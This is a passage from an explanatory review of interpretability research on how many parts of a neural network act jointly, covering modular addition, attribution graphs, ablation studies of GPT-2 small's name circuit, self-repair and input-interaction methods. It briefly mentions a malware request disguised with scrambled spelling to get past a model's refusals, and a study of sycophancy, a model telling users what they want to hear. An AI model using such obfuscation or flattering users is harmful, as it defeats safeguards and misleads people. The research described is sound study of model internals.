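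Their other evidence was strong for its time. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in about 1.4 million scores. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a polynomial of degree two in the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. Replacing those neurons with their polynomials raised the network's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the predictions much worse, but removing all the other frequencies improved them.

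The low count is less impressive than it looks, because the network has only two inputs. A network that had memorised all 12,769 sums would also have three-term relations, of the form "this a, this b, this answer". Networks trained on part of the table first memorise that part, and learn to answer new sums correctly much later. If the parts are the two inputs, the number of terms in each relation is the same before and after this change, but the number of separate relations drops from thousands to a few dozen.

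### How the network multiplies

The 2023 study did not explain how neurons that only add and cut off negative totals manage to multiply. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, answered this for a transformer with constant attention, which can do no more than add the circle positions of a and b. Each neuron applies ReLU to a wave with its own shift φ, and the weighted sum over many neurons approximates an integral over φ from −π to π:

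∫ ReLU(cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

Each neuron contributes one thin rectangle under the curve. The short relation holds for the group of neurons but not for any one of them, so a researcher who counted terms neuron by neuron would miss it. The scores also contain an extra factor, |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which weakens the signal for some pairs of numbers. This factor depends on a and b together, so a formula that includes it needs more than simple products of two waves.

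In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU network to add modulo 23, then replaced ReLU with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with x² but fell to about 4%, roughly chance, with x or x³. ReLU(x) equals x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 terms cancel across the neurons, and x² can replace |x|.

Replacing ReLU with squaring makes the network a bilinear layer, whose terms can be counted exactly. Squaring the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b gives twice their product, plus the square of each. The product creates a peak at a + b, and the two squares create peaks half as high at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 8, 11 gets the highest score, and there are false peaks at 6 and 16. A proof by He and colleagues shows that the correct peak is the highest when the neurons' shifts are spread evenly enough.

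Accuracy was also perfect with x⁴. A fourth power can multiply cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) together, which allows relations of five terms. The term count taken from a neuron's equation can therefore change while the network's answers stay the same.

Researchers have also revised the account of where a network first combines a and b. Earlier work distinguished networks that multiply the waves during attention, known as clocks, from networks that only add them there, known as pizzas. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) found that both types add. In each, the total entering a first-layer neuron is close to one wave in a plus one wave in b, a sum of order one. They conclude that the clock does not occur naturally. Some of the disagreement may arise because Nanda and colleagues fitted products to the neurons' activity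 after ReLU, while the later work examined the totals before it.

The number of relations also stays manageable as the task grows. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) reports that in networks of one to four layers, the number of frequencies grows roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. The paper compares the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. The only whole number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each frequency similarly narrows the answer to a set of likely candidates, and the sets overlap at the correct one.

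Researchers could check every possible input here, and the right features turned out to have a formula that mathematicians already knew. Few behaviours of a language model are so easy to study.

### What depth does to the count

Suppose one bilinear layer computes y₁ = x₁x₂ and y₂ = x₃x₄, and the next computes z = y₁y₂. The relation between z and the y's has three terms, but z = x₁x₂x₃x₄, so its relation to the original inputs has five. Each layer can double the degree, so a stack of L bilinear layers can reach degree 2^L, which is 4,096 for 12 layers, even though each step has only three terms.

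Attention makes the growth faster. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) uses a form of attention that replaces the softmax with the product of two scores. This attention has degree five because it multiplies two queries, two keys and a value. If a transformer alternates it with bilinear layers, each pair of layers can multiply the degree by ten, so 12 pairs can reach a degree of a trillion. Anyone counting terms therefore has to specify which two points in the network the equation connects.

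Trained networks may stay far below these ceilings. Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, 2025) trained stacks of bilinear layers to read house numbers in photographs. They gave each layer an extra input that is always 1, which lets the layer pass on a quantity without multiplying it by another. In a three-layer network, whose ceiling is degree eight, interactions with this constant made up about 90% of the size of the first two layers' tensors. Those layers mostly added quantities, and the last layer did most of the multiplying.

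The accuracy figures also suggest that products of pairs are enough for most of this task. A linear model got 23% of the images right, a network with one bilinear layer 83.8%, and one with four layers 86.5%. Raising the maximum degree from two to 16 added 2.7 percentage points, and some of that may be due to the extra weights. However, reading single digits is a modest test of what depth can add.

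Dooms and colleagues saw the low order only when they took the whole network into account. Each stage seemed to use between 83 and 229 dimensions when they judged the layers one at a time, but between 2 and 13 when they considered how later layers use each dimension. An equation can contain many interactions that hardly affect the output.

Researchers can sometimes check an explanation even when the polynomial has a very high degree. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the weights of two networks made of sums and products to compare them, working layer by layer without writing out the full polynomial. The similarity is 1 only if the two networks compute the same function up to a positive scale factor. In one test, they trained a network to classify any image with a small black diamond as a 9. The measure detected the change, which comparisons on ordinary images missed.

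If someone expressed a decomposition as a network of this kind, the same measure could compare it with the original on all inputs, however many terms its relations have. This would avoid much of the difficulty of choosing interventions. But the measure weights inputs as if they were random noise, so a score that is high but below 1 does not guarantee similar behaviour on real data. The measure also requires the modified architecture, and the largest demonstration so far used a two-layer language model.

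### Holding attention constant

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) obtain short relations for ordinary language models in another way. They replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to all later layers. For a particular prompt, they run the original model, record its attention weights and the numbers it uses to normalise its activations, and then treat these as constants.

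With attention constant, a head simply passes on a fixed share of each value, and with normalisation constant, dividing by the overall size is multiplication by a fixed number. The total entering feature t is then a sum over earlier features s:

h_t = Σ_s a_s w_st

where a_s is the activity of feature s and w_st is a fixed weight for that prompt. Every effect has two terms, and researchers can draw the effects as arrows in a diagram called an attribution graph. The only non-linear step left is each feature's threshold, below which it stays off.

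The threshold introduces joint effects. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, completes "36+59=", one feature is active because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. This feature promotes answers that end in 5. The arrows into it are separate, but it needs both inputs to become active.

Adding contributions also limits what a feature can detect in one step. If a feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, its total input must also be positive for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs of totals contain the same four contributions. So no feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. The model needs an intermediate layer of features for particular combinations, like the one for 6 and 9. A graph with only two-term arrows can therefore represent a long joint relation as several steps.

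Because the graph treats attention as constant, the weight w_st may depend on queries and keys that the graph doesn't show. Wimsatt would recognise this as descriptive localization. In one example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows an arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but not why the model drew on that word rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their graphs are essentially useless in many such cases.

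### Bringing back queries and keys

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, restore part of what is missing. They write the activations at the query's position and at the key's position as sums of features, which splits the attention score into pairs:

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (f_iᵀ W f_j) + terms for biases and errors

Here a_i is the activity of feature i at the query's position, b_j is the activity of feature j at the key's position, and f_i and f_j are the features' directions. Each pair of features contributes a three-term relation.

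For "Aunt Sally", the important heads give high scores to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When Kamath and colleagues removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from the keys, the model predicted other common names for aunts.

Another example shows why pairs of features are necessary. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The combination of a yellow feature and a banana feature raises the scores of one group of attention heads and lowers those of another, and the combination of red and banana does the opposite. The answer depends on the colour and the fruit together, so a list of their separate effects would not explain it.

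The explanation of attention is still incomplete. A head's effect on a later feature also depends on the value it carries, so the full relation has at least four terms. The softmax adds competition from every other position, which Kamath and colleagues can examine only by hand. The number of pairs is also a practical problem. If 100 features are active at each of two positions, there are 10,000 pairs to consider for one head at those two positions alone.

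To follow individual heads, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream. Effects that pass through the MLPs are then no longer linear, and estimates of them may hold only for the prompt at hand. The short relations are now in the attention heads instead of the MLPs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces a newer method, ACC++, which identifies the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a pair of tokens. It needs only a single run of the model and no substitute for the MLPs.

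### How much falls into error terms

Attribution graphs match the model's output exactly only because they include error terms. An error term is the difference between what an MLP adds to the residual stream and what the features predict it adds. It enters the equations as a single number, but nobody knows how many parts it depends on.

| Measure from Ameisen and colleagues | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
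| Error in reconstructing MLP outputs | 18-layer research model | About 11.5% |
| Error in reconstructing MLP outputs | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
| Same top prediction when features replace the MLPs, without error terms | 18-layer research model | 50% of prompts |
| Share of the inputs to important nodes accounted for, in one example graph | 18-layer research model | 0.80 |
| Share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt, in the same graph | 18-layer research model | 0.61 |

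The last two figures describe a single graph, which Ameisen and colleagues offer as representative. About 39% of the influence on the output in that graph does not trace back to the prompt. Complete graphs are too large to read, so researchers prune them. Pruning typically removes about nine nodes in ten, and the share of inputs that the graph accounts for falls by roughly a fifth. In one example, that share was 0.87 for a graph with 236 nodes and 0.70 for a graph with 55 nodes.

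Other graphs explain much less. In the graph for a malware request disguised with scrambled capital letters and spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. Kamath and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to find out how Haiku recognises the correct option in a multiple-choice question.

A count of two for every arrow is therefore correct for the features but is weak evidence about the model as a whole. The example graph leaves two fifths of the influence unexplained, so it would fail most reasonable standards of sufficiency, however short its relations are. Ameisen and colleagues also disturbed the same features in their substitute model and in the real one, and found that the differences between the effects grew considerably from layer to layer.

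### Small effects among many features

Superposition adds many weak relations to any such account. The direct effect of one feature on a later one depends on how much the direction the first writes overlaps with the direction the second reads. Since superposed features overlap, almost every feature has some effect on almost every other. Researchers call the unintended effects interference.

A rough calculation shows how large the interference terms can be. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions of length 1 typically overlap by about 0.03. If 100 unrelated features are active with a strength of 1 and their effects have random signs, they add up to about 0.3, which is noticeable but tolerable beside an intended effect of 1. A million such features would add up to about 32, far more than the intended effect. Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once.

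Pairs are more vulnerable. If an attention head simply measured the overlap between features at two positions, with 100 active at each, the overlaps from its 10,000 unintended pairs would typically add up to about 3. Training can presumably arrange the directions better than chance, so real networks may do better.

Interference leaves the number of terms in each relation unchanged but makes the list of relations enormous. It can also put the wrong relations at the top when they are ranked by weight. Ameisen and colleagues examined a feature that promotes the names of games and found that many of its strongest connections were to features with no clear link to games. Two features that are never active together can still have a large weight between them, but that weight has no effect on the model's behaviour.

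They reduced the problem by multiplying each weight by a measure of how often and how strongly the two features are active together. Many more of the top connections then made sense. But the adjusted figures depend partly on the data, so they no longer describe the equations alone, and some tiny weights ranked near the top because their features are so often active together. The adjustment also hides inhibition. If one feature always keeps another switched off, the two are never active together, so the connection between them drops out of the list.

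## Counting terms by switching parts of a trained network off

Most trained networks have equations that are too long to count by hand, but anyone who can run a network can ablate its parts and measure the result. The experiment has four steps:

1. Run the intact network and record the behaviour measure. Then ablate each part alone and record how far the measure falls, which is that part's loss.
2. Ablate the parts in pairs, and compare each joint loss with the sum of the two separate losses.
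3. Ablate larger sets, chosen at random, and fit a model that contains only single and pairwise terms.
4. Use the model to predict the results of new ablations, and report its error.

If L(A) is the loss from ablating A, the joint effect of a pair is

I(AB) = L(AB) − L(A) − L(B)

Joint effects for larger sets follow the Möbius formula, with losses in place of v. The effects a(S) describe what parts add to a network in which everything is at the baseline, whereas these effects describe what an intact network loses when parts are removed. If the network has only two parts, this difference reverses the sign of their joint effect. If two parts are backups for each other, removing either one causes no loss and removing both causes the full loss, so I(AB) is positive. In the plural example, removing head A, neurons B or both causes the same loss of 3.4, so I(AB) is −3.4. A positive joint effect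 therefore suggests that two parts can replace each other, and a negative one suggests that they depend on each other.

Most of the experiments below stop after the second step, or compare the loss from one large set with the sum of its members' losses.

### How GPT-2 small picks out a name

The best-studied case is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John got to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the correct answer is Mary, the indirect object. They generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and items, and measured the behaviour by subtracting the other name's score from the correct name's score. The difference averaged 3.56, and the model scored the correct name higher 99.3% of the time.

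They worked backwards from the output using path patching. This replaces the signal that a head sends along one route, such as straight to the output, with the signal from a sentence about three unrelated people, and leaves the head's other routes unchanged. It identified the heads that write the answer, then the heads that those depend on, and so on. They found 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
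|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the position after it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", signal where the first one is |
| Induction | 4 | Send the same signal, with help from the previous-token heads |
| Subject inhibition | 4 | Steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise her score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
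| Backup name mover | 8 | Raise the score of "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

Further experiments checked each role separately. For example, when a name mover read a name, its output put that name among the top five candidates more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways, with each head's average activity on sentences with three different names as the baseline. In the first test, for faithfulness, they ablated all the other heads, and the circuit kept 87% of the behaviour measure, a gap of 0.46 from the full network. The second test, for minimality, was whether each head makes a difference once some other set of heads is removed. All 26 heads passed, although a few changed the measure by only about 1%.

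The third test, completeness, comes closest to asking whether the circuit is sufficient. One removes the same set of heads K from the circuit C and from the whole model M, and compares what is left:

incompleteness = |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

Here F is the average behaviour measure. The gap should be small for every K, but 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. Random subsets and whole classes gave small gaps. A search that added one head at a time to make the gap as wide as possible found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original measure. The sets with the largest gaps mixed heads from several classes, and nobody could say what they had in common.

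That failure is a measurement of a joint effect. The heads outside the circuit changed the measure by a net 0.46 when the circuit was whole, but by as much as 3.09 when certain heads were missing from it. Their importance depends on which other heads are running, so no list of separate effects can describe it.

The backup heads are the clearest example. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the measure fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to write the answer. They labelled the eight strongest of these as backups, though only four behaved much like name movers. Such heads are not needed for faithfulness. A simpler circuit without the backups or the negative heads had a gap of 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but it failed the completeness test more easily.

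The circuit did support one useful prediction. If the model finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra mention of John gave 0.4%. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit.

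They also left the model's MLPs out of the analysis. Removing any one of the eleven MLPs after the first layer did little harm, but removing all eleven destroyed the ability. The small losses may have added up, or the MLPs may be backups for one another. Only removing between two and ten at a time could distinguish these explanations.

### Repair after an ablation

Wang and colleagues suspected that backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They ablated whole attention layers, one at a time, on 1,209 prompts about facts. When they ablated a layer in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the score that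 the favoured token had lost.

A later attention layer and some late MLPs produced the repair. The attention layer increased its own contribution, much like the backup name movers. The MLPs normally lower the score of whichever token is ahead, and they lowered it less when that token had less support. If a head adds 1 to a score and a later MLP cancels 0.7 of it, removing the head lowers the score by only 0.3.

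The two negative name movers in GPT-2 small work in a similar way. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports that they account for 39% of the repair after the name movers are switched off.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads in several families of models on ordinary text. They compared a head's direct effect, which is how much it adds to the correct token's score, with how much the score falls when the head is ablated. If a head directly adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by 0.2, the rest of the network has repaired 0.3. The networks partly repaired the loss of many heads in later layers, but the amount varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

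Part of the repair comes from normalisation, not from backups. Removing a head usually makes the activations smaller, so dividing by their size amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, though they regard the figure as a rough guide. A few MLP neurons account for much of the remaining repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each layer, the neuron that compensated most for removing one head made up for at least 10% of that head's effect in over 40% of cases. In the model where they checked, the neurons responsible differed from prompt to prompt.

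The division depends on every part at once, so a count of terms can include joint effects between parts that have no other connection. One remedy is to hold the divisor at its normal value during the ablation. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this for the name circuit in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, and the backups kept about 80% of the extra importance they gain when the name movers are missing. The division therefore does not cause most of the backup behaviour in that circuit.

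Gong and colleagues also tracked where the repair came from. The three name movers contributed 2.52 to a measure that averaged 2.57 on their prompts, yet removing all three lowered the measure by only 0.28. The contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. That of the other 133 heads, which include the negative name movers, rose from −0.77 to +0.39, so these heads accounted for about half of the repair although they are not listed as backups.

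Single ablations understate a part's role because they measure its contribution minus what other parts do to make up for its loss. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ran the model on a sentence with three different names, which has no right answer, and restored one name mover head to its activity on the original sentence. This raised the measure by 2.58, while removing the same head from the intact network lowered it by only 0.29. Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant part can look identical in every measurement of single parts in the intact network.

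Rushing and Nanda are less worried about this for circuit discovery. Repair is usually incomplete, and a few parts matter far more than the rest, so an important part will often stand out even when repair hides much of its effect. This is reasonable if the aim is to list the main parts, but it doesn't help determine how many parts act jointly.

### Dividing one loss by order

The figures from Gong and colleagues allow a rough count for the name circuit. Ablating the three name movers to zero causes a loss of 0.28, ablating the eight backups causes a loss of 0.30, and ablating all eleven causes a loss of 1.30. The eleven separate losses add up to only 0.67. Ablating a backup causes an average loss of 0.046 when the name movers are present and 0.102 when they are gone. Subtracting these figures from one another divides the loss of 1.30 as follows.

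| Source of the loss | Order | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Single heads | 1 | 0.67 |
| Name movers with each other | 2 or 3 | −0.02 |
| Backups with each other | 2 to 8 | −0.07 |
| One backup with one or more name movers | 2 to 4 | 0.45 |
| Two or more backups with one or more name movers | 3 to 11 | 0.27 |

The last row comes from comparing two ways of removing the backups after the name movers have been removed. Removing each backup on its own gives drops that add up to 8 × 0.102, or about 0.82. Removing them all together gives a drop of 1.30 − 0.28 = 1.02. The extra 0.20 must come from sets with at least two backups. Sets made up only of backups account for −0.07 of it, so sets that also include a name mover account for 0.27.

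About a fifth of the loss therefore needs relations of four or more terms, which is more than the criterion allows. The true figure is uncertain because the inputs are averages and because large positive and negative effects may cancel within the 0.27.

The 0.45 probably comes mostly from pairs. In another experiment, Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in steps of a quarter, and the average loss from removing a backup rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. An interaction with two name movers would tend to grow with the square of the weakening, and one with three with the cube, so if such interactions were large, the rise should have been curved.

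Adding up the separate effects and these pairs would predict a loss of about 1.0 when all eleven heads are missing. The error of roughly 0.3 is about a tenth of the measure's value in the intact network. Someone could accept relations of three terms here if they allow an error of 15%, but not if they allow only 5%. A model fitted by least squares might do somewhat better.

Gong and colleagues designed their method to find backup heads, not to count terms. They measure how much each head's effect on the scores grows after they remove a known set of heads, here the name movers. This growth is the sum of all the head's interactions with the removed set, whatever their order, and measuring it takes only two ablations per head. Given one documented backup and one other head, the method ranks the backup higher 94% of the time. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar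 damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the growth is specific to the name movers. The best standard importance score for the intact network reached 67%. Looking for heads that tend to be active together with the name movers also requires no removal and reached 93%, but ablating the heads it picked matched ablating the documented backups less closely. Because the growth is a single sum, it doesn't show how many terms each relation has.

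Tests on pairs of heads show cooperation as well as redundancy. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the joint effects between the four subject-inhibition heads and the nine heads that feed them. All 36 were negative, ranging from −0.004 to −0.503, as expected in a chain. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) used a different measure on 45 pairs from the same model and also found the strongest cooperation between an induction head and a subject-inhibition head. Pairs with the same role were mostly redundant.

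However, the sign of a joint effect can be misleading. The subject-inhibition heads have positive joint effects with both negative name movers but are not backups for them. Removing one of the negative name movers normally raises the measure by 1.25, but by only 0.62 if a certain subject-inhibition head is already missing. The two losses are −1.25 and −0.62, so the joint effect is about +0.63. It is positive because the negative name mover lowers the measure less when the subject-inhibition head is missing.

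Testing one pair of heads can also miss an interaction with a group. One backup head had a joint effect of 0.008 with the strongest name mover and 0.596 with all three name movers. The difference might come from pairing the backup head with each of the other two name movers, or from interactions among larger sets of heads.

In the oddest result from Vaidyanathan and colleagues, ablating the 26 heads of the circuit lowered the model's score by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The heads outside the circuit improve the score when the circuit is intact, but make the wrong name more likely when it is ablated.

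There is less evidence from other behaviours. On a task that involves completing a span of years, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing one early MLP reduced performance by 0.37, removing another reduced it by 0.52, and removing both reduced it by 1.11. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) reports that pairs of parts in a model with 1.5 billion parameters have joint effects too large to ignore.

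*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) examined sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear. Ablating the six most important heads together did only 17–24% as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. The paper attributes this to heads compensating for one another, but a chain would explain it at least as well. If six heads each depend completely on the rest, removing all six does the same damage as removing one, which is a sixth of the sum, or 17%. Ablating ten heads together did 96% as much damage as the sum for one kind of sycophancy and 127–148% for two others. A researcher could therefore conclude that the heads depend on each other, act separately or replace each other, depending on which heads she grouped together.

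### What the benchmarks reward

Researchers now compare methods for finding circuits on a shared benchmark, *MIB* (2025). Each method ranks the parts of a model by importance. The benchmark builds circuits of increasing size from this ranking and scores the method by the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. The best methods either estimated each part's effect from gradients or learned which parts to keep by adjusting the whole selection at once. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a later competition on the same benchmark, reports that combining several methods and filtering out parts with unstable contributions improved results.

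These are improvements in finding small, faithful circuits, but a circuit can be faithful and still lack a backup. Filtering could make this problem worse if a part's contribution is unstable because it depends on other parts. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) argues that a complete circuit must include every input to a step, whether the step needs all of its inputs, needs only one of them, or adds them up. If either of two inputs is enough and the circuit contains only one, removing the circuit leaves the other working.

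*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) instead searches over sets of heads. Its method, JuntaLearner, ablates many sets, starting with large ones and moving to smaller ones, and gradually favours the heads in the sets whose removal does the most damage. It can also hold some later heads at their normal activity so that they cannot compensate for the ablated ones. In GPT-2 small, ordinary ablation gives the backup name movers a score of 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14. With later heads held at normal activity, the name movers score 1.16 and the backups 0.60, which agrees much better with what the heads do in the intact model.

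They tested the method on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On every model, starting with large sets of heads gave better circuits than training on single heads from start to finish. This is the best sign so far that joint effects matter for finding circuits in a model with 8 billion parameters, although some of the gain may come from an easier search. On *MIB*'s public test set, their circuits also beat those of a strong recent method on three measures: the damage from removing the circuit, how specific that damage was to the task, and a version of faithfulness that penalises circuits for outperforming the full model. The output is still a ranking of heads, so researchers can use it to choose which heads to study but not to determine how many act together.

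### Interactions among words

A larger body of work switches off parts of the input instead, usually by hiding words, and measures their joint effects on the output. The mathematics is the same, but the relations are among words rather than parts of the network. Suppose an answer depends on a single word, and information about that word passes through five heads in a row, each useless without the others. The interaction has order one among words and order five among heads. If a single neuron responds only when twenty particular words are all present, the interaction has order one among parts and order twenty among words. Short relations among words are therefore not evidence of short relations among heads, or the reverse.

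Methods that score joint effects among words used to handle only about 20 inputs, because 20 inputs can be switched on or off in about a million combinations. *SPEX* (2025) handles about 1,000. It assumes that only a few coefficients in the Fourier expansion matter, and finds them with an algorithm borrowed from error-correcting codes. On long inputs, it reconstructed the outputs of language models up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score each word separately. On questions that require combining several facts, the interactions it found also matched those that human annotators had marked.

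The gain shows that joint effects matter on these tasks, which the researchers chose because they require combining information. The relations could still have many terms, because the assumption limits the number of interactions but not the number of words in each. For example, fifty interactions among ten words each would satisfy it.

ProxySPEX, the successor method, aims to get the same kind of result from fewer runs of the model. Butler and colleagues cite earlier findings that transformers have few large Fourier coefficients and that networks tend to learn long interactions by building on shorter ones. If that is typical, a search can start with short interactions and extend them. It would miss a pure XOR of three words, which has no shorter Fourier terms to start from. Both methods treat the model as a function of on/off switches, so one could apply them to attention heads by ablating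 heads instead of hiding words.

Quanshi Zhang's group makes the boldest claims about order. They calculate Harsanyi dividends among words, image regions or stones on a Go board, and call these AND interactions because each one takes effect only when all its inputs are present. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) found only about 20–80 sizeable interactions, with nearly all the others close to zero. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* adds that high-order interactions usually had small effects.

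The group has also proved that interactions must be sparse under certain conditions. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) lists three. The network must have no interactions of extremely high order, such as those among more than 70 stones. Its output must fall steadily as more of the input is hidden. Its score must not be too low for partly hidden inputs or too high for complete ones. The first condition assumes part of what counting terms is meant to find out, and a limit as high as 70 doesn't show whether three terms are enough. The second can fail in ordinary language. Hiding "not" in "not bad" makes a review look negative, and hiding "bad" as well makes it look neutral again.

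The measured sparsity also depends on the method. Newer work from the group divides each output between AND interactions and OR interactions, where an OR interaction takes effect if any of its inputs is present. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) gives the division as

v_and(T) = ½v(T) + γ(T),  v_or(T) = ½v(T) − γ(T)

where T is the set of visible inputs. The researchers choose every γ(T) to make the total size of all the interactions as small as possible. This can be a sensible simplification. An OR of ten words requires 1,023 AND interactions but only one OR interaction. However, there are as many free numbers γ(T) as there are measurements, so some of the sparsity comes from the fitting. The point that Posfai and colleagues make about genetics applies here too: different coefficients can describe the same data equally well. The relation itself is also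 no shorter, because an OR of ten words still has eleven terms.

The group's own comparison supports this. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) reports that the newer method finds sparser interactions than the original. These interactions also generalise better from one network to another, which is stronger evidence than sparsity that they are real, since fitting for sparsity does not guarantee generalisation. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) applies the same fitting procedure to the prompts of large language models, so its interactions are also sparse partly by design.

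Noise is also a problem, because it distorts high-order effects the most. In *Where We Have Arrived*, the group estimates the noise and removes it during fitting. This is reasonable, but it could also remove genuine high-order interactions that are weak.

### The gap in current large models

The evidence on heads shows that pairwise effects are common and sometimes larger than the separate ones. In the name circuit, larger sets contribute a smaller but noticeable share. These results support only limited generalisation, because researchers chose the circuit partly for its simplicity and found its backups only because they looked for them. Even in GPT-2 small, the 45 pairs in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* are less than half a percent of the 10,296 possible pairs of heads.

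Completing all four steps for this circuit would take little compute. A model with every single and pairwise term for its 26 heads has 352 coefficients, so a few thousand random ablations would be enough to fit it and test it on ablations not used in the fit. The test would give a typical error for three-term relations, which can't be calculated from the published totals.

Gong and colleagues and *Slaying the Hydra* test larger models, with up to 8 billion parameters. Their methods combine interactions of all orders, so the results do not show how well pairs alone would predict the behaviour. Both also treat heads as the parts and mostly study behaviours that show up in a single token. It is unknown how far the findings apply to features, weight components or long chains of reasoning.

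The most capable models are harder to study because their developers keep the weights private. Outsiders can still hide words in the prompt and record the answers, as *SPEX* did with GPT-4o mini, but only someone with access to the weights can ablate the network's heads.

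## What a low or a high count shows

A researcher who completes all four steps of the ablation test on a large model may find that single parts and pairs account for almost everything, or for far less. Either result could mislead her about whether her decomposition is sufficient.

### Short relations are always available

Anyone who is free to add parts can meet the criterion's limit for any behaviour that consists of on/off signals, because NAND gates alone can compute every function of binary inputs. A NAND gate takes two binary inputs and outputs 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. Sending its output to both inputs of a second NAND gate reverses that output, so the two gates together make an AND. A ten-way AND relates eleven terms if one looks only at its inputs and output, but nine two-way ANDs can replace it. These take 18 NAND gates, each of which relates three terms.

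The same is true of any neural network that runs on a digital computer, because the hardware consists of gates with only a few inputs each. A list of everything the gates do would describe the network exactly, in short relations, but would explain almost nothing about it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, present neural networks as an example of the pitfalls of reductionism, because researchers understand each low-level part but not the system.

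The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce made a similar claim about relations in general. According to his reduction thesis, we can construct any longer relation from relations of three terms, but we can't construct every relation of three terms from relations of one and two. For example, "Ann sells Bob a book for £5" has four terms. We can split it into two relations of three terms that share an offer: Ann makes an offer of the book, and Bob accepts the offer for £5.

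"Ann gives Bob a book" is harder to split. We could introduce an act of giving, with Ann as its giver, Bob as its recipient and the book as its gift, which makes three relations of two terms. But the act now appears in all three relations, and Peirce's rules let us join only two places at a time. Stating that the same act fills all three places already requires a relation of three terms.

The thesis depends on this restriction and on having enough objects to serve as offers and the like. The philosopher W. V. Quine, working without the restriction, proved in 1954 that a single two-term relation is enough to restate any theory in standard logic, if one may add objects such as ordered pairs. The two results are compatible because they allow different constructions.

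Neither Wimsatt nor the mathematics of interactions provides a principled reason for stopping at three terms. Peirce's thesis comes closest, but it also implies that every relation can meet that limit, so no system would count as holistic under the criterion.

For continuous quantities, Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved a comparable theorem in the 1950s. Any continuous function of n inputs, each between 0 and 1, equals

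f(x₁, …, x_n) = Σ_{q=0…2n} Φ_q( Σ_{p=1…n} φ_qp(x_p) )

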